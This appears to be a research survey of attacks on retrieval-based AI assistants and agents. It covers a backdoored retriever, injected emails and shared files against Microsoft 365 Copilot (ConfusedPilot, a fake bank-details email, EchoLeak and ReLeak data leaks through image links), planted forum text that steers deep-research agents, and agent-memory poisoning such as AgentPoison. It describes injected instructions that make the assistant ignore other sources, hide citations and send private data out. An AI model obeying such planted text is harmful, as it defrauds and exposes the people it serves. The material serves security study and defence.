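Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor, even when the smallest 30% of the weights were deleted first. On HotpotQA, answers to triggered questions still scored about 25 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 54 to 56 for clean questions.

A second component can help against a backdoored retriever only if it has enough influence on the ranking and the attacker hasn't tampered with it too. Dai and colleagues combined their edited retriever with keyword search, which made up 30% of the final score, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. A reranker might rank the attacker's unrelated text lower, but it is also a downloaded model, so an attacker could tamper with it too. In a small test, editing a reranker raised its average relevance score for the attacker's text from 0.000 to 0.999.

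## Microsoft 365 Copilot: hijacking an assistant through email and shared files

Usually only an insider can plant text in a company's private files. But if the company's assistant also searches employees' email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to the corpus by sending a message. When an employee asks a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, searches their mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites. A language model then answers from what the search returns.

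Only employees can question Copilot, and it is meant to retrieve only text that the person asking has permission to open. These rules don't limit who can add text to the corpus, so a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as a confidential memo. Copilot handles both with the employee's access rights. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because someone can trick it into doing things they don't have permission to do themselves.

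Bargury (2024), in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, lists three things an attacker needs: a way in, control over the model's instructions, and a way to cause harm. The first two roughly match the retrieval and generation conditions. Laboratory tests, which end when the model gives its output, seldom cover the third. In a company, the attack achieves nothing until someone acts on the false answer or private data gets out.

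### ConfusedPilot: a false report from a colleague

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker is an employee who can share a file through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company documents, but can't open or change the victim's other files. In its example, a regional manager has written a report showing rising sales. A saleswoman shares a false report showing that the same sales fell steeply. The sales director then asks Copilot how sales are going.

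Copilot retrieved the false report because it was about the subject of the question. That alone wasn't enough, because Copilot presented both reports with a link to each, and a director who sees two contradictory reports will probably ask who wrote them. Single planted passages often failed in laboratory tests too, so one failure on Copilot is weak evidence of how often such a report would work, but it does show how citing sources can expose a planted document.

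The researchers then added short instructions to the false report. When an instruction gave the report precedence over all other documents, Copilot answered from it alone and never mentioned the genuine report. When they also added an instruction not to cite it, Copilot left out the link, so the director couldn't see who had written it. Labelling the report confidential made Copilot refuse to answer questions about the sales. This jamming attack took one sentence, whereas Shafran and colleagues needed thousands of queries for theirs.

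Copilot indexes files at intervals, so its answers changed only after a delay. RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled SharePoint with documents made from HotpotQA, asked the same question repeatedly, and recorded when the answer changed. With 100 genuine documents and a single malicious one, Copilot began relying on the malicious document after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents, this took 406 seconds.

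Deleting a file also took time to have an effect. Copilot kept using the false report for about 42 seconds after its author deleted it, and the link in the answer no longer worked. If the director saves that answer in a new document, the false figures stay in the corpus even though the original is gone. Copilot could also reveal the contents of a confidential document for about 164 seconds after it was deleted.

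The paper gives no success rates. In several of its sample conversations, Copilot combines the genuine report's revenue figures with the false report's percentage falls and attributes both to the false report. Either Copilot mixed up the two documents or the researchers wrote the conversations as illustrations. The paper reports no fix by Microsoft. It discusses Prompt Shield, a Microsoft tool for detecting injected instructions, and warns that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks and may block legitimate questions.

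### Zenity's email about a supplier's bank details

At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, showed that an outsider could do something similar by email. He presented five ways of manipulating Copilot, and Fortune (2024) noted that all of them rely on using it as designed.

In the best-known of them, the attacker had no account at the company and sent an employee one email. The email contained a question the employee was likely to ask about a supplier's bank details, followed by an answer with the attacker's account number. As in PoisonedRAG, the text was retrieved because it resembled the question. The email also contained instructions to treat this text as a search result and ignore all other sources. When the employee asked for the supplier's details, Copilot gave the attacker's account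 number and cited a reputable-looking file.

That reference removes the protection that defeated the plain false report in ConfusedPilot. According to Bargury's slides, the user's screen received the details behind each reference, but the model did not. So a reference did not prove that an answer came from the cited file. The slides also show that Copilot didn't distinguish between messages from inside and outside the company.

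The attacker has to guess what a user will ask, but someone in an accounts department will sooner or later ask for a supplier's bank details. The account number is also private, so the model can't check it against what it learned in training.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case. PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning*, which reproduces the catalogue's text, lists it as an exercise, although Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* makes it sound like a real theft by describing the victim transferring money to the attacker. Microsoft said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems, but named no specific fix.

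### EchoLeak: an email that sent private data out

Unlike an attack that plants a false answer, an attack that steals data doesn't depend on the user believing what Copilot says. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

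EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws, worked without the victim clicking anything. Aim Labs, the research group of a security company that Cato Networks later bought, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that anyone able to email the victim could carry out the attack.

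The team didn't know which encoder Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the email's wording to it. They wrote one long email, expecting Copilot to split it into passages and index each one separately. The passages named different routine office subjects but repeated the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

Suppose an employee asks about parental leave. Copilot retrieves the company's policy along with a passage from the attacker's email. The model follows the instructions in that passage, picks out the most sensitive information it has been given, and puts it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker's server. The employee sees at most a broken image. The instructions also keep Copilot from citing the email.

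Several separations between trusted and untrusted content had to fail for this to work:

| Separation | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email from internal files | Copilot treats a stranger's text as less trustworthy | Copilot retrieved both into one prompt |
| Instructions from reading matter | A classifier keeps injected instructions away from the model | The classifier passed the email |
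| The email from other text in the prompt | The email has no influence over private data | The model selected private data as the email instructed |
| The answer from outside addresses | Copilot removes links to outside sites | The attacker's address stayed in the answer |
| The browser from the attacker's server | The page loads images only from approved sites | The request still reached the attacker |

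Ravia considers the third failure in the table the central one and calls it an *LLM scope violation*, in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Microsoft could fix the failures in the filters around the model one by one, but it is harder to stop one document from directing how the model uses another, because the assistant is designed to combine documents.

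The attack could steal anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and files retrieved for the current question. That is much less than the employee's whole mailbox, but each new question could add more.

Microsoft made its first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on June 11. The changes reportedly included removing some links and images from outside content and adding options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

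Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. Because Microsoft can search its own server records, its statement is some evidence that no such attack happened. But victims would have had little to report, except perhaps an image that didn't load.

### Two severity scores for the same flaw

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both and gives the assumptions behind the 7.5. The attack works over a network, is easy to carry out and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. It can expose a great deal of confidential data but can't alter any. The scoring system, CVSS 3.1, adds a value for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw to one for the damage:

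$$3.9+3.6=7.5$$

The formula gives 8.6 if the assessor decides that the damage extends beyond the flawed component to systems under separate control, and 9.3 if the assessor also counts a small effect on data integrity. These two changes would account for Microsoft's figure, in which case the disagreement is about how far the damage reaches. Neither score measures how often the attack succeeds.

### Separating outside text, private data and outgoing requests

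To leak data as EchoLeak did, a system must have three things in the same session: text from an untrusted source, private data, and a way to send a request out without the user's approval. Let $u$, $d$ and $o$ equal 1 when each is present and 0 when it is absent. A system is safe from this kind of leak if it always keeps

$$u\cdot d\cdot o=0$$

Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, so that it holds even when the model follows every instruction in a malicious email.

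Each way of keeping the rule limits what the assistant can do. An assistant that ignores outside email ($u=0$) can't summarise a customer's complaint. If it reads outside email only in sessions without internal files ($d=0$), it can't compare a supplier's offer with the budget. Blocking unapproved outgoing requests ($o=0$) probably limits an office assistant least, since it seldom needs to load a picture from an unknown website. Rehberger recommends not showing links or images from untrusted sites, and telling the user what the assistant will do, and with what data, before it acts.

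Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text in the prompt and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This is easier to implement but less reliable, because the marks are also text, which the model may ignore. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a document. For example, an employee might ask it to summarize a sales report according to the company's guide, and a model that ignored all retrieved instructions couldn't do that.

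The rule doesn't prevent false answers. Zenity's attack needed no outgoing request from Copilot, because the employee would make the payment. Blocking text from outside the company wouldn't have stopped ConfusedPilot, where the attacker was a colleague. The safest way to handle payment details is to check them against a record that neither outsiders nor most employees can edit.

### More leaks since EchoLeak

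Other assistants have had similar flaws. PromptRiskDB records that in August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that a post in a public Slack channel could make Slack's assistant expose a key from a private channel. In September 2025, the security company Radware described ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's side couldn't detect it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware described it.

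Two of the Copilot flaws that researchers found in 2026 started with malicious links. SearchLeak, published in June, required the victim to click one. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US database 7.5, because their assessments differed on whether the attack needed the user to do anything. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak had been higher than the database's. CoSnitch, which Microsoft had patched by August, combined malicious links with entries planted in Copilot's persistent memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

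On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three more attacks that began with an unopened email, described by Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*. As before, Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked an ordinary work question, and followed its instructions. The data left in three different ways:

| How the data left | Microsoft's fix in 2026 | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in an environment meant to have no network access | September 17 | 8.6 |
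| A link in an Office or PDF file that Copilot created | November 11 | Not confirmed |
| An image in Copilot's answer | November 15 | Not confirmed |

The attack through created files worked even after the conversation had ended. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests Microsoft's servers sent out the data one to eight minutes later, when they processed the file in the background, and the employee didn't have to open it. A rule against unapproved requests therefore has to cover everything the assistant produces, including what appears on the screen.

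Cato knew of no attacks on customers. However, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato judged too little had improved since EchoLeak. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and Copilot's newer abilities to write files and run code had created new ways for data to leak. Blocking these one at a time does not make the model any less likely to follow instructions in the next email. Finding new ways to leak data may also be getting easier, since Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

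### What demonstrations and success rates can each show

None of the Copilot demonstrations includes an attack success rate. Researchers usually adjust an attack until it works, then publish that version. Even success on the first try would be weak evidence that an attack is reliable, because an attack that works only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first try. Zenity and Cato also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publish successes.

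A demonstration does show that every step can work together on the real product. For a leak through email, the overall success rate is a product of several probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{leak}]=\Pr[\text{retrieved}]\cdot\Pr[\text{passes filters}]\cdot\Pr[\text{model obeys}]\cdot\Pr[\text{data gets out}]$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. EchoLeak showed that all four were above zero in a product that thousands of companies used, for an attacker who couldn't see inside it. Most laboratory tests cover only retrieval and the model's response. GPT-4o nearly always obeyed Chang and colleagues' order to email all of the user's contacts, but if a filter had stopped nine out of ten such messages before they reached the model, the whole attack would have succeeded less than 10% of the time.

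Laboratory tests can show why an attack works. Zhang and colleagues, for example, removed parts of the HijackRAG passage to see what each contributed. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for EchoLeak, so it is unclear how much its success depended on the choice of office subjects. Outsiders can't run the test now because Microsoft has changed the system. An experiment on an open model can be repeated for years, though few companies may still use the model by then.

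*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates controlled experiments, observations on real systems and confirmed incidents. It warns that evidence for each step of an attack from different experiments doesn't show that anyone has carried out the whole attack. This problem doesn't apply to EchoLeak and ReLeak, because researchers ran each attack from the email to the leak. Both are still observations on a real system, not confirmed incidents.

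## Deep-research agents: poisoning answers through public comments

An attacker who emails a company's staff can affect that company's assistant, but a comment on a public forum can affect any AI system that finds it through a web search. *Deep-research agents*, which break a question into parts, run many web searches and write a long report with citations, seem unlikely to be affected this way. Their searches vary from run to run, so an attacker can't copy the search wording into a planted passage, as PoisonedRAG does with the user's question. One comment would also probably have little effect on a report that draws on dozens of pages.

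Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that different questions about a topic often lead deep-research agents to the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to many of these pages. Their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), adds a short recommendation to one of them. The attacker needs an ordinary account on the site and a search engine to find the pages that keep coming up.

### How often the same page comes back

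The researchers measure a page's reach by its *recurrence*. Let $Q$ be a set of questions about one topic and $R_A(q)$ the pages that agent $A$ retrieves for question $q$. The recurrence of page $u$ is

$$\rho_A(u;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[u\in R_A(q)\big]$$

If an agent retrieves a forum thread for 8 of 11 questions, the thread's recurrence is 8/11, or about 0.73. A thread with high recurrence may not affect the agent's answers, because the agent may cut the relevant part for length or ignore it when writing.

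Zhang and colleagues asked three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. All three systems received Google results through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini to write. The topics included cancelling a cable subscription, restaurants near Austin, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. People often want advice from other users on these topics, and manipulating that advice could be profitable.

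Eight sites whose users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of the retrieved pages. More than half of those pages came from Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

The 176 questions consist of 16 originals and ten rewordings of each, written by a language model. The high recurrence therefore mainly shows that rewording a question doesn't change the search results much. This stability helps an attacker who can't predict how people will phrase a question, but the recurrence is weaker evidence that one page would come up for many different questions on a subject.

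### Changing the search results without changing the web

To avoid the risk of misleading real people by posting false recommendations on real sites, the researchers built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and its search service. If the agent's search results include the target page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to what the agent receives from that page. Otherwise it changes nothing, so the attack works only when the search engine would have returned the page anyway.

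For each system and topic, the main target was the user-written page that the system had retrieved most often in normal runs. A language model was shown at least 80% of the topic's questions, wrote a paragraph promoting an invented product or business, and then shortened it to about 13 words. In the main test, GEOSTORM added those words to the search snippet, the extract of about 25 words shown with each result. The three agents normally see only the snippet for Reddit pages, because Reddit blocks their simple page requests.

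In one run, the sentence planted in the snippet of a thread from Austin's food forum praised a restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread.

The snippet test gives the attacker an advantage that a real attacker might lack. A search engine's snippet shows only part of a page, and that part may not include a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. In the simulation, the snippet included the planted words every time the page came up.

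### Results by system

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target page: exposure rate | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| One target page: report cites it, after exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| One target page: report names the product, after exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| One target page: report names the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Three target pages: report names the product, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
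| A whole forum section: report names the product, all runs | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

With one target page, Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented product in 50.6% of those:

$$0.606\times0.506\approx0.307$$

That gives the overall rate of 30.7%. According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51% of reports cited the planted text, but those figures are the rates at which reports named the product after exposure. Over all runs, the range is 22 to 37%.

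Zhang and colleagues call Co-STORM the most susceptible system, and it is once it has retrieved the planted text. But STORM named the invented product in more of its reports. STORM retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink, so it is probably more likely to retrieve the planted text.

OmniThink resisted better because of how it selects text. Co-STORM adds every snippet to the notes it writes from. OmniThink cuts what it retrieves into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of the report, keeps only the three whose embeddings are closest to that section. Planted text therefore has to be selected at this step as well as retrieved by the search. When the attack covered a whole forum section, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but it named the product in only 23.1% of the exposed runs, so the share of all runs that named the product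 was slightly lower than when the attack covered one page.

A test of different text lengths on the cable questions fits this explanation. Lengthening the text from 8 to about 21 words raised the rate after exposure from 15% to 100% for Co-STORM and from 43% to 89% for STORM. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, up to 131 words. But the researchers didn't test OmniThink without its selection step, so other differences between the systems may also have contributed.

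Results also varied by topic. After exposure, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of reports and STORM did so in 100%, but for an invented cryptocurrency the rates were only 30% and 0%. The researchers suspect that the model is more likely to discount claims about an unknown coin. The figures for single topics are rough. For the cable questions, for example, Co-STORM's rate with 13 planted words was 41% in the main test and 72% in the length test.

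The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o-mini, now an old, small model, was the most vulnerable of the five that Dai and colleagues tested with false passages. A current model might repeat an unsupported recommendation less often.

### When the agent reads the whole page

A 13-word sentence is prominent in a lengthened snippet because it makes up about a third of the text. To test less prominent text, the researchers added about 130 planted words to the very end of complete archived Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. They targeted three pages per topic, and the planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved.

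After exposure, Co-STORM still named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the one-page snippet test and find only modest falls. The three-page snippet test is a closer match, and the rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in that test. Over all runs, the rates fell further, to 18.8% for Co-STORM, 30.7% for STORM and 18.3% for OmniThink, because the target pages also came up less often. Even so, a paragraph at the bottom of a long thread got the product named in roughly a fifth to a third of the reports.

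### A supplement that doesn't exist

Another test asked more varied questions, on a subject where bad advice can cause physical harm. The researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit forums about peptides and other substances, most of which the FDA hasn't approved. They chose substances with little or no good evidence of benefit, and questions from people deciding whether to take them. Co-STORM answered from snippets, and the planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

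The planted text reached Co-STORM for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports recommended the compound, or 46.5% of the exposed runs and 10% of all runs. The rate after exposure is close to the 50.6% in the main test, so the overall rate is lower almost entirely because a smaller share of runs was exposed. When the questions really differ, one page reaches a smaller share of them.

The researchers counted a recommendation whenever the compound's name appeared in the report. In their published example, the report says that some users had switched to the compound for better results, which a reader could easily take as advice, but other mentions may have been weaker.

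The researchers chose this subject because Reddit moderators had complained of companies planting posts about such products. All 46 recommendations happened inside the simulation, so they are an estimate of what such posts could do to an agent like Co-STORM and don't show that any real post has done it.

### Three defences

Blocking the eight user-written sites stops the attack as tested, since every target was on one of them. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and another model rated its reports 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30. The paper offers little other evidence for its claim that blocking makes reports worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes and would hardly change if first-hand advice were lost. That seems right, because a restaurant guide without diners' opinions could read just as smoothly,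 but it means that how much blocking harms the reports is still unmeasured. A fixed list also misses other places where the public can write. Several of the sample reports cite the cable company's own customer forum, which isn't on the list.

The researchers then tried three detectors based on perplexity, which can catch the garbled passages of some older attacks. On 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones, the detectors scored an AUROC of 0.615 to 0.675, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The planted text was more fluent than what people had written, so a filter against odd text would discard genuine comments first. Reversing the filter would penalise people who write well. The snippets with planted text also contained genuine text, which may have made them harder to tell apart from the others.

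Having a language model check each snippet might work better. The researchers estimated that checking the user-written pages would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33 to 61%. They didn't measure how many planted recommendations such a check would catch, or how many honest ones it would remove.

Comparing finished reports didn't help either. Poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity to the clean report on the same question, where 1 means the same meaning. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Two answers to one question should be more alike than answers to two questions, so two clean runs of the same question would be a fairer baseline. That baseline would probably lead to the same conclusion, though, since the attack changes a sentence or two in a report of about 550 words.

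### What happens on the live web

GEOSTORM can't intercept searches that run on a company's own servers, so the Cornell Tech team could record only the citations in finished reports from OpenAI's and Google's research agents. User-written sites accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research (12.1%) and 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research (0.4%). Gemini cited one YouTube video on cancelling the cable service in 19 reports, so it too returns to the same editable pages. OpenAI's agent may retrieve few such pages, or read them without citing them. We can't tell from these percentages what either agent would do with a planted comment. The team didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation, or how long the same pages stay at the top of the search results.

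The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes tests of two related attacks. SIREN repeatedly rewrites web pages until an agent ranks a chosen product first. In an earlier study, forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites. In October 2026, two teams published live tests of commercial AI search using harmless made-up information.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied *data voids*, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. They invented 56 claims, such as a reason why small aircraft are always red, and published one page for each. To imitate someone looking up a rumour, they then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims, using the key terms from each page.

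The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a citation. For the 41 pages on an established site or submitted to Google by hand, the rate was 42.3%. These figures imply that the other 15 pages, which the researchers left for search engines to discover, almost never appeared. Sceptical wording in the question made little difference. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. The researchers counted a response as a success even if it warned against the page it cited, so the share of users misled would be lower than 31%.

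Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's and several Chinese ones. They recorded which websites each service cites most, then posted articles on those sites from ordinary accounts. They put distinctive phrases in each article so they could tell when an answer had used it. Eight of the ten services cited an invented concept within a week. For each topic, the rates below are measured from the day a service first cited one of the articles on it.

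| Subject of the planted articles | Services that cited them within a week | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating their phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a subject already under discussion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its phrases, so a citation often had no visible effect on the answer. Existing discussion of a subject seems to protect it, but the three subjects also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause.

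The site an article appeared on mattered more than the number of articles. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the services often cite always showed up before its counterpart on a site they rarely or never cite. The less-cited sites needed at least 20 articles to get any response, and 40 articles on the researchers' own blog got none within a week. The team deleted all the articles from the first experiment after 11 days, but some services kept citing them until the test ended four days later.

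These live tests include the indexing and moderation that WARP leaves out. However, nobody else had written about most of their subjects, while WARP's planted text had to compete with real restaurants and antivirus programs. The weak result for the opinion topic is a reason to doubt that WARP's rates would hold on commercial services, but it comes from new articles on a single subject. A comment on a page that a service already cites might do better.

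### Marketing, demonstrations and deception

Companies already pay for this kind of influence. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or mention it, much as search engine optimisation aims to rank pages higher in search results. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer publishes clear specifications for a real product so that chatbots will cite them.

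The features that help legitimate pages get retrieved are easy to fake. Guerra and colleagues analysed which pages ChatGPT retrieved for difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms or statistics had slightly more than twice the odds of being retrieved, while polished prose lowered the odds by about a third. These are correlations and may partly reflect the sort of page that answers such questions. But a search system does not distinguish invented statistics from real ones, and the team put invented statistics into most of its own pages.

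Several demonstrations show that planting a false claim takes little effort. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes how a BBC reporter wrote a page on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim.

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a commercial version of the trick, which China Media Project (2026) describes in English. According to the news site Huanqiu, an industry insider bought a GEO program online and entered details of a fitness band that didn't exist. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented user reviews and a top rating, and posted two of them on accounts he had prepared. Two hours later, an AI model used one of those two articles as its source when it recommended the band to older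 users and repeated its absurd features, including "quantum entanglement" sensing.

Liu and colleagues bought such a service. For $14, a vendor published 13 posts about an imaginary imaging technique within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The researchers had posed as scientists promoting a recent publication, so the vendor may have believed the technique was real. The purchase shows that the service can work, and that this vendor either didn't check the claims or didn't care that they were false.

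In all three cases, the people who planted the falsehood were testing the system. Evidence about companies acting for their own benefit is less complete. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button tells the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are real businesses covertly manipulating users who asked only for a summary. However, the finding doesn't show that the companies' products are bad or that the assistants obeyed, and the technique works through the assistant's memory rather than through search results.

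On Reddit, the evidence comes from moderators. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement because companies were secretly posting there to influence chatbots. The moderators may well have noticed the problem independently of Zhang and colleagues, who present such changes as a response to publicity about their own work. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which covers their study, says the outlet had reported the ban a week earlier.

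One moderator described a thread in which a user asked for advice about cholesterol, posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app, and added a link to the app once people had replied. The moderator suspects that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. 404 Media doesn't report that any chatbot repeated the thread's content. Reddit told the outlet that it has 20 years' experience of removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that they are human.

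The reports closest to proven deception come from China. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) lists fake reviews that influenced people buying coffee machines, and an invented expert presented as a doctor at a leading hospital. If accurate, these accounts go beyond demonstrations, because ordinary consumers were misled. The newspaper found in June that the trade had continued after the broadcast under blander names such as "source management". Vendors typically ask an AI system about the client before and after their campaign, and count the job as done if the brand now appears. This is a poor test of success, since answers vary from one run to the next. It also suggests that vendors are selling a mention, whether or not the answer is true.

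Regulators and search companies have begun to respond. After the broadcast, Chinese regulators warned of "data poisoning", according to Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026). Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the May 15 change clarified existing rules without adding new ones.

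Such rules are hard to enforce because an AI answer shows the address of the page it cites, but not who paid for the page. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites within minutes of each other, and AI citations of pages only an hour old. The posts they bought came from accounts with a history of promoting unrelated businesses. A single 13-word comment from an established account would show none of these signs.

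## Agent memory: planted records that return in later tasks

A planted forum comment affects a research agent only when a search returns it, and a search for the next question may not. But many agents also save some of what they read in a memory that they search before later tasks. An attacker who gets text into the memory once can then affect sessions that have nothing to do with the page or email the text came from.

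### How a record gets from one session to another

An agent's memory is a corpus that the agent writes itself. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) distinguish two kinds of memory that researchers have mostly studied separately, though a personal assistant needs both. Conversational agents store facts about the user, such as preferences and contacts. Agents that carry out tasks store records of past requests and the steps taken, and retrieve the records closest to a new request as examples to follow.

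Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the cycle as two formulas. Let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$ and $M_{t-1}$ the memory left by earlier sessions. The agent first retrieves

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

and uses it to do the task. Afterwards it updates the memory with the record of the session, $\tau_t$, which includes whatever its tools returned:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

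The attacker only has to get text into one $\tau_t$. Suppose an email claims that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent that acts on the email may leak one invoice even without a memory. If it has a memory, it may store the claim as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice.

Storage adds a step before the retrieval and generation conditions, because the update $U$ may summarise the text, merge it with other records or drop it:

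$$\Pr[\text{changed}]=\Pr[\text{stored}]\cdot\Pr[\text{retrieved}]\cdot\Pr[\text{model follows it}]$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

### Three ways to plant a record

The best-known attacks differ mainly in how the planted record enters the agent's memory. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes to the memory directly. In MINJA, the attack from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only asks the agent ordinary questions. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false records of past successes through a document.

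| | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemoryGraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to the memory, and a trigger in the user's request | A user account on an agent whose users share one memory | A document that the agent reads and whose code it runs |
| Agents tested | Driving, question answering, health records | Health records, web shopping, question answering | One data-analysis agent |
| Stored or retrieved | All retrieved records were poisoned in 81.2% of tests | The agent produced the planted reasoning for 98.2% of attack queries | 47.9% of retrieved records were poisoned |
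| Behaviour changed | Target action in 59.4% of tests after retrieval; harmful outcome in 62.6% of all tests | 76.8% of later test queries | Not measured |

AgentPoison's attacker looks for a trigger $x$ that moves any request containing it into an empty region of the embedding space. With $E$ as the encoder, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ as the centres of clusters of ordinary requests, and $\bar E(x)$ as the average embedding of requests with the trigger, the search minimises

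$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert$$

The first term pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones, and the second keeps them close together. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they lie in the same region, which has almost no other records. Twenty planted records were enough among 23,000 driving records, four among 10,000 encyclopedia passages and two among 700 health-record tasks. A test counted as a successful retrieval only if every retrieved record was poisoned, so RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover these cases.

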